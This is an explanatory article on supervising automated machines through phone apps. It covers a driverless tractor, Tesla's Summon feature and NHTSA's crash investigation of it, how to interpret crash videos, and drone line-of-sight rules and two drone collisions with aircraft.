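John Deere announced a driverless version of its 8R tractor in January 2022. The farmer takes it to the field, sets it up and starts it with a swipe in a phone app. Six pairs of cameras cover all directions, and software classifies each part of the picture in about a tenth of a second. If the software detects an obstacle, the tractor stops. The app alerts the farmer and shows pictures from the cameras, and a person then decides whether the tractor can continue. The app also shows live video and working data, and lets the farmer change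 settings such as speed and ploughing depth.

The tractor makes the urgent decision and leaves the slower one to a person. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* cites a study which found that automation may be better suited to handling a failure when time is critical, while a human should take over in most other cases. At 8 km/h a tractor travels 22 cm in a tenth of a second. Remote operators in the field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles needed 29 seconds to understand a scene, and a tractor that had not stopped would travel 64 m in that time.

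A late answer delays work but does not cause a collision. A tractor that pulls a 12 m wide implement at 8 km/h covers 9.6 hectares an hour, so a twenty-minute wait leaves about 3.2 hectares unworked. On a dry day before rain, that gives the supervisor a strong reason to answer quickly, and perhaps without looking properly.

False alarms add to the temptation. If the tractor stops ten times a day, mostly for dust, tall weeds and shadows, and only one stop in 200 is for a person, the farmer will clear about a month's worth of false alarms between real ones. Wolfe's results suggest that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it appears so rarely. Approving a software agent's requests by phone can encourage the same habit.

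The picture can also be out of date. A child who was visible when the tractor stopped may have moved under the implement by the time the farmer opens the app. The app should show a new picture from every side before it allows a restart. The tractor should then check its surroundings again, sound a warning and wait several seconds before moving. If part of the area near the machine is out of view, someone has to go and look.

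Alerts also have a more basic limit, because the tractor can send them only about what it has detected. If its cameras miss a person lying in the crop, it does not stop and the farmer gets no message. Someone supervising a summoned car may notice what the car has missed. In a field, the equivalent protection is keeping people out, which is feasible on a fenced farm but much harder where a public footpath crosses the land.

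### When the connection fails

A stop command may not reach the machine if the link has failed. In a sound hold-to-move design, the phone repeatedly signals that the button is still down, and the machine stops when it no longer receives those signals. A design that sends only a "button released" message is unsafe because that message can get lost.

The designer has to decide how long the machine may keep moving without a signal from the phone. If the phone signals ten times a second and the car stops after five missed signals, a car at 10 km/h travels about 1.4 m before it begins to brake. Allowing two seconds without a signal would avoid many needless stops in a concrete garage, but the car would travel 5.6 m before braking. At 2 km/h it would travel only 1.1 m in that time, so a slow machine can work with a poorer connection.

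For a car that needs constant supervision, stopping is nearly always right, and the UN rules require it. A stationary car does little damage, other drivers can usually see it, and the supervisor can walk over to it. A drone has no option as easy as stopping, because it has to stay in the air or come down somewhere.

Once the car has stopped, it should hold its brakes, switch on its hazard lights and stay stopped, even if the link recovers. The supervisor's thumb may still be on the button, and they may have looked away or started walking towards the car. The app should therefore require them to let go and press again before the car moves again, much as the robot switch does after a hard squeeze.

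A machine can stop in a dangerous place. A car may stop behind a reversing lorry or across the exit of a fire station, and a farm vehicle may stop on a railway crossing. Moving a few more metres could then be safer than standing still, but the machine would be moving without a supervisor and relying on the same sensors that the supervisor was there to back up.

Planning the route avoids most of this conflict. The operator can mark places where the machine must not stop, and let it enter one only when the connection is good and the far side is clear. If the link fails halfway across, the machine can continue at walking pace to the nearest safe place, as long as its sensors show a clear path. The UN rules for remote parking contain no such exception, so a car approved under them has to stop when the link fails, and its supervisor should keep it away from these places.

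A driverless tractor, by contrast, can reasonably keep working through a short break in the phone connection, as long as its obstacle detection works and it stays inside the field's boundary. The farmer is not preventing collisions from moment to moment, and many fields have such poor mobile coverage that a tractor that stopped whenever the phone lost its signal would get little done. How long the tractor may continue should depend on how likely it is that someone will enter the field. Because the farmer cannot stop it from the phone during the break, anyone working nearby needs another way to stop it, such as a radio stop button.

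Before relying on any of these arrangements, the operator should deliberately break the link. On the empty, level site used for timing the stop, the supervisor can hold the button down while a helper switches off the phone's wireless connections as the car crosses the chalk line. The distance the car travels past the line shows how long it keeps driving without a signal. Restoring the connection while the button is still held down shows whether the car starts again by itself.

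## Reading the crash record of phone-summoned cars

Tests on an empty site show how a car responds to a supervisor who is ready to let go. The best public evidence of what happens when owners summon cars in ordinary car parks comes from PE24033, a preliminary evaluation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At this early stage of an investigation, NHTSA decides whether a possible defect needs a closer look.

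### From 16 reports to 159 incidents

NHTSA opened the investigation on 6 January 2025 based on 16 reports. One owner had complained of a crash with Actually Smart Summon, and the press had described at least three more. In all four, the car failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. The other 12 reports were complaints about similar crashes with the older Smart Summon. Several users of both versions said they had too little time to react.

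The investigation covered about 2.59 million Model S, X, 3 and Y cars. Tesla had not yet enabled the feature on the Cybertruck (Fortune, 2025).

Ten days later, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025). The agency was looking for three possible defects: a car that fails to detect or respond to its surroundings, a supervisor who lacks awareness or time, and an app that malfunctions, lags or loses its connection. It also wanted to know whether the app's fisheye picture made it harder for users to understand what was around the car.

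NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 after counting 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. Tesla reported 142 of the incidents, and the other 17 came from complaints to the agency. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked vehicles and short bollards. Nobody reported an injury, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, an inflated airbag or a car that had to be towed. NHTSA does not describe the 62 incidents that were not crashes. Given the definitions in its letter, some may have been app faults.

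### Where the supervision failed

In a Summon crash, the car usually misses something and the supervisor then fails to stop it in time. NHTSA does not separate these two failures for most of the 97 crashes, and it describes what the user did in only three. Owners' complaints add a few unverified cases. Together, these accounts show that supervision can fail at different steps, but not how often it fails at each.

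In many cases the supervisor probably could not see the hazard. When Tesla released Actually Smart Summon in September 2024, it offered the live camera feed "to guide your supervision", according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.27.25* (2024). But the feed did not show everything around the car during the early manoeuvres, when most impacts happened. A supervisor who walks around the car first can see obstacles that the app leaves out, such as a bollard.

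Other supervisors could see the car but apparently had no time to stop it. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11635046*, an owner describes standing outside a cinema, less than 20 feet (6 m) from the car, "with clear visibility". The car turned sharply as it left its space and damaged the driver's door. The owner was at about the distance the UN rules require, but a car leaving a space can hit the one parked beside it before anyone has time to let go.

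In the two crashes with snow-covered cameras, the warning was probably on the screen for much longer before the cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. The users may have ignored or misread the pictures. Or they may have been watching the car directly, as Tesla's older manuals advised, and so had little reason to check the app.

In the third crash that NHTSA describes, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not stop the car. The agency does not say where the user stood. A user waiting outside the garage might have seen the arm and expected it to rise, or might not have seen it.

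Experience can make this kind of waiting more likely. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11607101*, a disabled owner who relied on Smart Summon said it had never failed before the car reversed, veered left, ran over the lane bumpers and hit a pole. But beginners crash too. NBC Washington's *'No one in the car'* (Hogan and Yarborough, October 2024) describes a Model Y owner who tried Summon for the first time at a Maryland shopping centre. The empty car scraped a parked car with a woman sitting in it and, by her account, kept going after the impact. The owner told her it wasn't supposed to do that.

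### What the six updates changed

Tesla issued six software updates during the investigation, but a list NHTSA published in the public file shows only four different changes, because two of the changes went out under two numbers each. The list is more specific than the closing summary.

| Update released to existing cars | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 (two numbers) | Turns off one detector of blocked cameras indoors, in tunnels and near closed garage doors |
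| 20 and 30 January 2025 | Makes checks of the front cameras' visibility stricter |
| 6 February 2025 | Improves the car's model of which space around it is occupied, especially at moving gates |
| 11 September 2025 | Makes the car respond to gates detected by a separate system |

In its closing summary, NHTSA describes the 15 January change as an improvement in detecting blocked cameras. That may be true in a garage, where Tesla considered its other detection methods more accurate. But both snow crashes happened in car parks, so the stricter checks released later that month are more relevant to them.

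The gate problem outlasted the February update. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11686378* (2025), the owner of a 2026 Model Y says that on 31 July 2025 the summoned car went through an entrance gate arm in a parking garage, damaging both the car and the gate. The car probably had the February update, because by then Tesla had sent it to existing cars and was installing it in new ones. NHTSA's summary dates the last gate update to 20 November, but according to the list, Tesla began installing it in new cars on that date. Anyone judging whether a crash happened before or after a fix needs to know when that car received it.

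None of the six descriptions mentions a change to the app's pictures or to the stop command. The updates may make the car miss fewer things, but they do not give the supervisor the complete view that NHTSA found lacking.

### How many incidents is "a fraction of 1%"?

NHTSA's most quoted finding is that "a fraction of 1%" of millions of Summon sessions resulted in an incident. "A fraction of 1%" covers a very wide range of rates. The table compares the agency's count of 159 incidents with the counts that two higher rates would produce.

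| Assumed number of sessions | 159 incidents as a share | Incidents at 0.1% | Incidents at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.008%, or one in about 12,600 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 million | 0.003%, or one in about 31,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |

All of these rates are fractions of 1%. NHTSA may have divided 159 by the number of sessions and described the result loosely. But even if owners had reported only one incident in ten, the true rate would still be a fraction of 1%.

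At least one news report made the rate sound much higher. *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed*, on the CarComplaints website, changed the phrase to "only 1%". If 159 incidents were 1% of all sessions, there would have been about 15,900 sessions, but there were millions.

The exact number of sessions is missing because Tesla asked for it to be kept secret. NHTSA had requested weekly totals of sessions, along with their duration and distance. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that the figures would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. It later requested the same treatment for its assessment of the alleged defect, and then for details of the feature's testing and safeguards. Tesla had been more open about usage in 2016, when it told Consumer Reports that customers had used the first Summon safely "hundreds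 of thousands of times" in four weeks.

The missing distances also matter because a crash rate per session doesn't show how short Summon trips are. If there were 2 million sessions of 50 m each, the cars would have travelled 100,000 km in total, with a counted crash about every 1,000 km. Longer trips or more sessions would lower that rate. Comparing it with the rate for ordinary driving would be unfair, because most ordinary driving happens well away from bollards and parked cars.

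The count of 159 is probably too low. An owner whose car scratches its bumper against a post may repair the damage without telling Tesla or the government. Someone who returns to a scraped car may never learn that an empty car hit it. Minor impacts also leave fewer records than serious ones, because nobody calls an ambulance or a tow truck.

Another federal reporting system does little to fill the gap. An NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, but only those on publicly accessible roads. Summon is meant for private car parks and driveways, so it is not surprising that Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the order when the investigation opened. In August 2025 NHTSA also opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after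 they happened. The audit concerns late reports and is not evidence that Tesla hid Summon crashes.

The total does not seem to include even all the complaints that NHTSA did receive. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 13 complaints, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 17, but only two appear on both lists. The second list omits the disabled owner's crash into a pole and the crash in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11579954*, in which a summoned car scraped another car, though both are on the first. This is probably because NHTSA's letter to Tesla covered Actually Smart Summon and Dumb Summon but not the older Smart Summon. However, the closing list does include the cinema crash, which the car's owner dated to June 2024, three months before Actually Smart Summon came out. The 159 incidents are therefore not a total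 for every version of Summon since 2016.

The absence of injuries is more reliable than the number of crashes, because people are more likely to report an injury than a scratch. But it does not show that the risk of injury is zero. If the 97 crashes were a random sample, finding no injuries would be consistent with an injury rate of up to about 3% of crashes (a standard approximation, three divided by the number of cases).

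### What the closure means

NHTSA closed the investigation because incidents were rare and minor. The agency wrote that the closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", and it can act again if circumstances change. According to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*, the agency determined that the updates had adequately addressed the problems. The closing summary describes the updates' purpose but gives no crash rates before and after them.

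The severity of the crashes probably mattered a lot in NHTSA's decision to close the Summon investigation. Electrek contrasts the closure with NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system performs in poor visibility. That investigation involved nine crashes, compared with Summon's 97, but one person had died and another had been injured. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall.

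The closing summary also leaves out several subjects that NHTSA had planned to examine, including the car's top speed and the effect of connection delays on stopping distance. Someone deciding whether to allow Summon at a site can reasonably take the closure as evidence that serious harm has been rare so far, but it doesn't help them judge whether a supervisor there could stop the car in time.

### How to read a video of a crash

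Videos can add details that a government summary leaves out, but they seldom show the supervisor. These steps help to separate what a video shows from what viewers assume:

1. **Confirm that the car was using Summon.** Drivers can be wrong about this. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Driver Tries To Blame Crash On Software*, describes a driver who blamed a crash on Autopilot, which the car almost certainly did not have.
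2. **Find the supervisor.** Note where they stood and how far away they were. If they are out of shot, their position is unknown unless a witness or a log supplies it.
3. **Work out what they could see.** A security camera on a roof may show a gap that a parked van hid from the supervisor. Consider the app's pictures separately, since the supervisor may not have been looking at them.
4. **Time the hazard.** Start when the hazard came into the supervisor's view. If it was there all along, start when the car turned towards it or should have begun to slow down.
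5. **Look for the release.** If the car slows before the impact, the supervisor may have let go, or the car may have braked by itself. The two look the same from outside.
6. **List what only the logs can settle.** Leave those questions open until somebody produces the logs.

Timings taken from a clip are reliable only if it runs at normal speed, and the car's apparent speed can help show whether it does. A car 4.75 m long that takes 2 seconds to pass a lamp post is moving at about 8.6 km/h. Summon's reported top speed is under 10 km/h, so if the car seems to be moving at 20 km/h, either someone has sped up the clip or the car was probably not using Summon.

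NHTSA's letter suggests what the logs may contain. For each crash, the agency asked for the supervisor's distance from the car, the Summon mode, the versions of the car's software and the app, and any alerts. It also asked for the speed at impact and the time between the release of the button and the impact.

The release time in a crash log may be later than the moment the supervisor let go of the button, because the phone's command takes time to reach the car. If the car received the command 0.2 s after the impact and the link delay was 0.3 s, the supervisor let go 0.1 s before the impact. An investigator therefore needs to know which device recorded the time and whether the two clocks agreed. Even a perfect log of the button would not show where the supervisor was looking.

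Owners may struggle to get these records. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11705753*, an owner says Tesla wanted a diagnostic fee to read the logs after a crash involving an automated feature, though not necessarily Summon. Logs can also become part of a dispute, as they did in a 2016 Utah incident that Teslarati covered. A business can avoid relying entirely on the logs by filming the car and the supervisor, and by recording the phone's screen if the app allows it.

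### The Spokane jet and a filmed demonstration

The best-known Summon video appeared on Reddit in April 2022. It is a phone recording of what looks like security footage from Felts Field, an airfield in Spokane, Washington. A Tesla Model Y drives into the frame and under the tail of a parked Cirrus Vision Jet, and the car's windscreen and roof hit the aircraft, according to Motor Trend's description in Boing Boing (2022). The car then keeps moving slowly and turns the jet around, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Hits Parked Jet, Spins It Around*.

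A spokesperson for Cirrus confirmed the type of aircraft and put its price at $3 million to $3.5 million, according to Complex. The person who posted the video claimed that the owner was using Smart Summon. Neither that person nor the airfield had replied to questions when The Verge's *A Tesla vehicle using ‘Smart Summon’ appears to crash* (2022) came out.

Some reports drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. Notebookcheck's *Video shows summoned Tesla Model Y crashing into Cirrus Vision jet* took the car's slow, straight path as a sign that a careless owner was not watching. But the owner could have been watching and expected the car to stop, or seen clear ground under the jet's tail and not realised that the car's roof would hit the tail. AVweb reasoned that the operator had to be nearby because Summon apparently works only within line of sight. Tesla told owners to keep the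 car in sight, but the software enforced only a distance limit.

The car's movement after it hit the jet is the most informative part. GearBrain explained in 2019 that Smart Summon stopped the car when the owner lifted their finger. So if the feature was active and the connection was working, the owner was probably still holding the button at impact and for at least a moment afterwards. They might have been looking elsewhere or clenched the phone in alarm.

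Far more is known about a demonstration that NBC Washington filmed at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-testing organisation. David Aylor, who runs its active safety tests, summoned a Model 3 from about 200 feet (61 m) away. The car arrived without trouble on the first try and drove around a dummy pedestrian on another. On a later run it turned towards an SUV and Aylor stopped it, and on the last run it hit a kerb.

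| Question | Spokane, 2022 | Demonstration, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the car using Summon? | The person who posted the video said so | Yes |
| Where was the supervisor? | Unknown | About 61 m from the parked car at the start |
| When did the hazard appear? | The jet was there throughout, but nobody knows when the owner could see it | The car turned towards the SUV; the timing at the kerb is unknown |
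| When did the supervisor let go? | Unknown, but probably after the impact if Summon was active | Before the car reached the SUV; unknown at the kerb |

Aylor's stop shows that an expert who expects trouble can prevent a collision from a distance. The kerb is harder for a supervisor to see. From 61 m away, a kerb 15 cm high is only about 0.14 degrees tall, although the car may be much closer to the supervisor when it reaches the kerb.

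### Why shared videos are a biased sample

People share videos of cars that hit jets, but rarely of cars that arrive safely. Suppose one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, and a crash is 1,000 times as likely to appear online as an uneventful trip. Crashes would then make up about 9% of the videos, roughly 900 times their true share of trips.

Some people summon their cars only to film them. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla Smart Summon react to a runaway “shopping cart”* describes an enthusiast who simulated a runaway trolley in front of a summoned car and had earlier set up a test that would summon a car into a river. Such tests may show how the car handles an unusual obstacle, but their results cannot be combined with those of everyday trips.

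The first people to use a new feature also have no experience with it. Autoblog (2019) reported that within two weeks of Smart Summon's release in 2019, owners had posted one video of a Tesla hitting a garage wall and another of a vehicle reversing into a Tesla. Such early videos reflect both faults in the car and mistakes that owners might not repeat. Videos can also be biased in the feature's favor, since a company or an enthusiast may publish only the successful takes.

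A single authentic video can still prove that something is possible. The Spokane footage is good evidence that a Tesla can drive into the tail of a parked jet and keep pushing, but it doesn't show how often summoned cars do anything similar.

### What independent testers found

Testers can avoid some of this bias by deciding what to try before they know the result. In 2016 Consumer Reports set out large objects that a family might leave in a driveway, including a duffel bag and a bicycle, and the first version of Summon failed to stop before hitting them. The magazine considered the risk relatively low because the car moved slowly.

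Consumer Reports tested Smart Summon on a Model 3 in 2019, over several days at and near its Connecticut test track, according to Governing. The car could leave a space, steer around stationary objects and stop for pedestrians, but the feature worked only intermittently. In one private car park, it operated in one section, then misidentified another as a public road and shut down. Jake Fisher, who led the testing, said owners were getting a chance to take part in "a kind of science experiment", according to CleanTechnica's *Consumer Reports Calls Tesla Smart Summon “A Science Experiment”* (2019).

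These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because Tesla has since changed the control, the sensors and the software. They were also too small to measure how often rare crashes happen. Even 300 trips without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, only that incidents happen on fewer than about one trip in 100. Confirming a rate as low as one in 12,600 would take about 38,000 trips without an incident.

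A business that summons cars every day will learn more, and sooner, if it also records each time a supervisor lets go to prevent a collision. Events like Aylor's stop in front of the SUV would never reach a complaint database. Three such stops in 300 trips would be a clear warning, even if no car was damaged.

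## Supervising a drone through its app

A drone does more by itself than a summoned car because it cannot simply stop when it loses its connection. When the remote pilot lets go of the control sticks, a typical camera drone hovers and uses satellite navigation to hold its position against the wind. It can fly a route marked on a map, follow a moving person, and brake or steer around obstacles it detects. It can also return to its takeoff point and land. DJI (2025), a manufacturer with about 70% of the global market according to NBC 7 San Diego, lists this return-to-home function among its safety systems, along with height limits and sensors for nearby obstacles and approaching aircraft.

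The pilot usually attaches a phone or tablet to a handheld controller, which provides the radio link. The app shows the live camera picture, the drone's position on a map, and its height, speed, distance, battery charge and signal strength. Nearly all of this is about the drone itself. A camera that points forwards or down does not show a helicopter approaching from behind, and the map can show other aircraft only if they broadcast their positions and the drone or the app can receive those broadcasts.

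### How flight changes the task

A drone flying away at 10 m/s is 600 m from its pilot after one minute. The DJI Phantom 4, a 2016 model, is about 13 inches (33 cm) across, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2017 collision. At that distance, it fills about 0.03 degrees of the pilot's view, a sixteenth of the width of the full moon.

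Eyesight tests give a rough idea of how far away a pilot can usefully watch such a drone. The smallest letter a person with normal vision can read is one-twelfth of a degree tall, and the smallest detail they can make out is a fifth of that size. A Phantom looks as small as that letter at about 230 m, so beyond that the pilot will struggle to tell which way it is pointing. At about 1.1 km, the whole drone looks as small as that smallest detail. These distances are calculated from geometry and have not been tested with drones. A white drone against a bright cloud disappears sooner, while one with lights is visible from further away at dusk. A pilot who looks down at the screen may also be unable to find the drone again.

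A remote pilot has little time to move a drone out of the way of another aircraft. A firefighting pilot quoted by the U.S. Forest Service flies at about 150 mph, or 67 m/s. A drone descending from 90 m at 3 m/s needs 30 s to reach the ground, and the aircraft covers 2 km in that time. The remote pilot therefore has to notice the aircraft when it is more than 2 km away. The aircraft's crew cannot be expected to avoid the drone, because a Phantom looks only as big as the smallest readable letter at 230 m, and the aircraft covers that distance in less than three and a half seconds.

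A drone in flight also can't be stopped safely by cutting its motors, because it would fall. From 30 m, it would reach the ground after about 2.5 s at up to 87 km/h. Hovering is the closest alternative, and it works well if the drone is heading for a wall. But a hovering drone keeps using its battery and is still in the way of an approaching helicopter. Descending clears the helicopter's path but can endanger people underneath. A remote pilot therefore has to decide where the drone should go, while the supervisor of a summoned car only has to decide whether to stop it by letting go.

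### Return-to-home, and how it goes wrong

At take-off, the drone records its position as the home point. It returns there if the pilot presses a button, if the battery runs low or if the link fails. On a typical model, it climbs to a height the pilot has set, flies straight to the home point and lands. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot correct or cancel the return until the connection comes back.

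Several things can go wrong:

- **The return height is too low.** A drone set to return at 30 m will fly towards a 40 m building and rely on its obstacle sensors, which can miss thin wires and work poorly in the dark.
- **Something is overhead.** Links often fail when a drone goes behind or beneath something solid. If it is under a bridge or a tree, climbing may be the worst thing it can do.
- **The home point is wrong.** The drone may have taken off before it had a good satellite fix. If it took off from a boat, the boat has probably moved.
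- **The wind is against it.** A drone that can fly at 15 m/s covers 4 km in four and a half minutes in still air. Against a 10 m/s wind, it needs more than 13 minutes.
- **Another aircraft is in the way.** Unless the drone can detect the other aircraft and react to it, it carries on along its straight line.

The pilot can prevent some of these before take-off by setting the return height above the tallest obstacle in the area and checking the home point on the map. It also helps to test return-to-home over open ground, first with the button and then by switching off the controller while the drone is close by. A flight plan should not depend on return-to-home, because it takes control from the pilot just when the drone may need to avoid something.

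### The rules on keeping a drone in sight

In the United States, a regulation called Part 107 covers most non-recreational flights by small drones. The remote pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight without any aid except glasses or contact lenses, so watching the camera picture does not count. They must be able to tell where the drone is, how high it is, and which way it is pointing and moving, and to watch the surrounding airspace. The pilot may look briefly at the screen as long as they could see the drone by looking up.

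The rules require a pilot to be able to tell which way the drone is pointing. By the eyesight estimate, a pilot can do this with a Phantom only within a few hundred metres, unless its lights help. The controller works at up to 3.1 miles (5 km), so a strong signal on the screen doesn't show that the flight is within the rules.

EU Regulation 2019/947 has a similar requirement for its "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no authorisation. The pilot must keep the drone in sight unless it is following the pilot at no more than 50 m. The UK kept largely the same system when it left the EU. The usual height limit in all three places is about 120 m (400 ft).

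A second person, called a visual observer, can watch the drone and the sky while the pilot looks at the screen or wears video goggles. In the US, the two must be able to communicate throughout, and the drone must stay close enough for the pilot to see it without the goggles. In the EU and UK open categories, the observer must stand beside the pilot. Using an observer therefore does not allow the drone to fly further away. Relaying a warning also delays the pilot's reaction. If the observer takes two seconds to explain what they have seen, an aircraft at 150 mph comes 134 m closer, so the two should agree on short commands such as "down" before take-off.

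### Rules for flight beyond sight in late 2026

A pilot who wants to fly further needs special permission. In the US this has usually been a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the EU and UK, such flights normally fall into the "specific" category, where the operator must assess the risks and obtain an authorisation or, in some EU cases, declare that the flight fits a standard scenario.

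The FAA is preparing a general rule, Part 108, to make these flights routine. Publishing the proposal on 7 August 2025 gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the rule since 10 July. Anyone planning a flight in the US should check whether the final rule has been issued and when it takes effect.

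The proposal's right-of-way rules are its most contested part. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone flying under Part 108. According to Ryan, the exceptions would include aircraft near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on these rules in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would communicate and avoid collisions.

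The practical reason for the proposal is that a drone can more easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. But a crew can yield only to a drone they have noticed, and if it is the size of a Phantom, they might have only a few seconds. Larger drones, bright lights and cockpit equipment that picks up the drone's position would all help.

The FAA has also begun a second phase of trials under its BEYOND programme, covering drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, August 2026).

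### Two collisions out of the pilot's sight

Two American collisions show what can happen when a pilot supervises a distant drone through a screen. In the first, a Phantom 4 hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York, and the NTSB investigated. In the second, a drone hit a Super Scooper, a plane that collects water and drops it on fires, over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The main official account of the second collision is *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California.

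| | Staten Island, 21 September 2017 | Palisades fire, 9 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pilot | About 2.5 miles (4 km) | At least 2.5 km |
| What the pilot could see | A map on his tablet, but neither the drone nor the helicopter | Not the drone; what was on his screen is unknown |
| Flight restrictions in the app | None shown, although two were in force nearby | Restrictions were in force; what the app showed is unknown |
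| Damage to the aircraft | A dented rotor blade and cracks in the fairing and a window frame | A hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing |
| Result | The helicopter landed safely | The plane was out of service for four days |

#### The helicopter near Staten Island

The Phantom took off from Brooklyn at 7:11 pm. About three minutes later, two Black Hawks flew past about a mile from the pilot. The drone was half a mile beyond them, along the same line of sight. A Black Hawk is about 20 m long, so at that distance each would have looked wider than the full moon. The pilot told the NTSB that he did not see or hear the helicopters.

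At 7:19 pm the operator pressed the return-to-home button, and the drone turned back towards Brooklyn. Thirty-six seconds later, the app warned that the battery had only enough charge for a direct return. The app then lost data from the drone for about nine seconds, probably because the drone was near the limit of its range. The data came back just before the collision, roughly a minute after he pressed the button. By then the helicopters had turned round and were flying west at about 300 ft, close to the drone's height. The co-pilot saw the drone suddenly appear and lowered the helicopter at once, but there was not enough time to avoid it.

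The NTSB found that the drone had worked as expected. It concluded that the probable cause of the collision was the pilot's failure to see and avoid the helicopter because he had deliberately flown the drone beyond line of sight. His incomplete knowledge of the rules contributed. If he had looked up, he might have seen the helicopters, but at 4 km a Phantom spans less than 0.005 degrees of the visual field, so he could not have judged whether the drone and the helicopter would collide.

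The pilot had flown 38 times in the previous 30 days, and earlier that evening he had sent a drone 1.8 miles away and above 547 ft. Each uneventful flight probably made the next one seem safer. Recreational pilots did not need training at the time, and he relied on the app to tell him whether he could fly.

The app gave no warning for two reasons. DJI had switched off its warnings about temporary flight restrictions, without telling users, after a fault stopped some authorised pilots from unlocking restricted areas. The pilot's tablet also had no mobile connection, so it could not have downloaded the restrictions at the launch site even if the function had been working. The pilot could not tell from the app whether it had found no restrictions or lacked current information. A simple improvement would be to show when the app last updated its restrictions, and to display "not available" when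 it has no information about them.

#### The firefighting plane over the Palisades

The second pilot launched his drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. He flew it towards the fire and lost sight of it before it hit the plane, which had two people on board. All firefighting flights stopped for 30 minutes, according to NBC 7 San Diego.

The pilot pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports a sentence of two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution for the repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded plane. DroneDJ's *Jail time, $156K fine for DJI drone pilot in LA wildfire crash* (2025) also reports 30 days of home detention. The $156K in its headline is roughly the fine and restitution combined.

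We can learn less about supervision from this collision because the NTSB did not determine a cause. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (2025), the FBI had jurisdiction, and the NTSB planned neither a report nor a public file. The public accounts don't establish whether the drone was flying on the pilot's commands or returning by itself.

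In both cases the pilot said he did not know what his drone had hit. The first waited about half an hour for it to return, decided it had fallen into the water and learned of the collision when the NTSB contacted him. Investigators had traced him through a serial number on a motor left in the helicopter. The second pilot's lawyer said his client assumed the drone had petered out or hit a tree. The prosecutor pointed out that the pilot admitted the drone was his only after the FBI had searched his home. These explanations were convenient, but the confusion is plausible because a flat battery, a tree and a collision with an aircraft can all look like a lost signal on the screen. A pilot who loses a drone where crewed aircraft might be flying should report it at once rather than wait for it to return.

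### Should the app stop the flight?

Geofencing is software that keeps a drone out of certain areas. On 13 January 2025, four days after the Palisades collision, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the US with warnings that pilots can dismiss. The timing made the change controversial, but the change came too late to have caused the collision. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofencing and that it had failed, according to Courthouse News. That could mean a fault, missing data or a misunderstanding of what the feature did.

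DJI argues that geofencing was always meant to educate pilots and that regulators make the operator responsible. It also says geofencing could delay rescue teams and businesses, because a pilot with instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the drone. DJI reports no evidence of increased risk after a similar change in Europe, but gives no figures. A critic quoted by NBC 7 San Diego called the change inexcusable because DJI has the technology to stop such flights.

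A warning works only if the pilot reads and obeys it, whereas a block protects people even when the pilot is not paying attention. DJI's complaint about delays is a reason to speed up unlocking, but not necessarily to remove the block. A reasonable compromise would be to block flights near active wildfires by default and let verified emergency services unlock them immediately. The block would still depend on current data, which the Staten Island pilot's tablet did not have.

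Pilots may also expect a block that no longer exists. In December 2025 a defence lawyer wrote to a federal court in Oregon that his client had believed his drone would not operate in a restricted area (Haub (2025), in *United States v. Devin P. Montgomery*). The lawyer was asking for a lighter sentence and so had a reason to stress this, but a pilot whose earlier drone would not take off near an airport could easily make the same mistake. It is safer to assume that the drone will fly wherever the pilot sends it.

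### Where pilots look

Even a pilot who keeps the drone nearby does not watch it all the time. Someone filming alone has to look at the drone to keep it clear of trees and at the screen to frame the shot. Even trained camera pilots tend to favor the screen, because they notice a badly framed shot at once, while most of the seconds they spend not watching the drone pass without trouble. A drone at 10 m/s travels 30 m during a three-second look at the screen. Holding the controller high helps a little, because it keeps the drone near the edge of the pilot's vision and reduces how far they have to move their head.

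Difficult shots near obstacles are safer with an observer, or if the pilot lets the drone hover before studying the picture. Hovering first is like letting go of Summon's button before looking at the phone, except that the pilot also has to check that nothing is approaching the drone.

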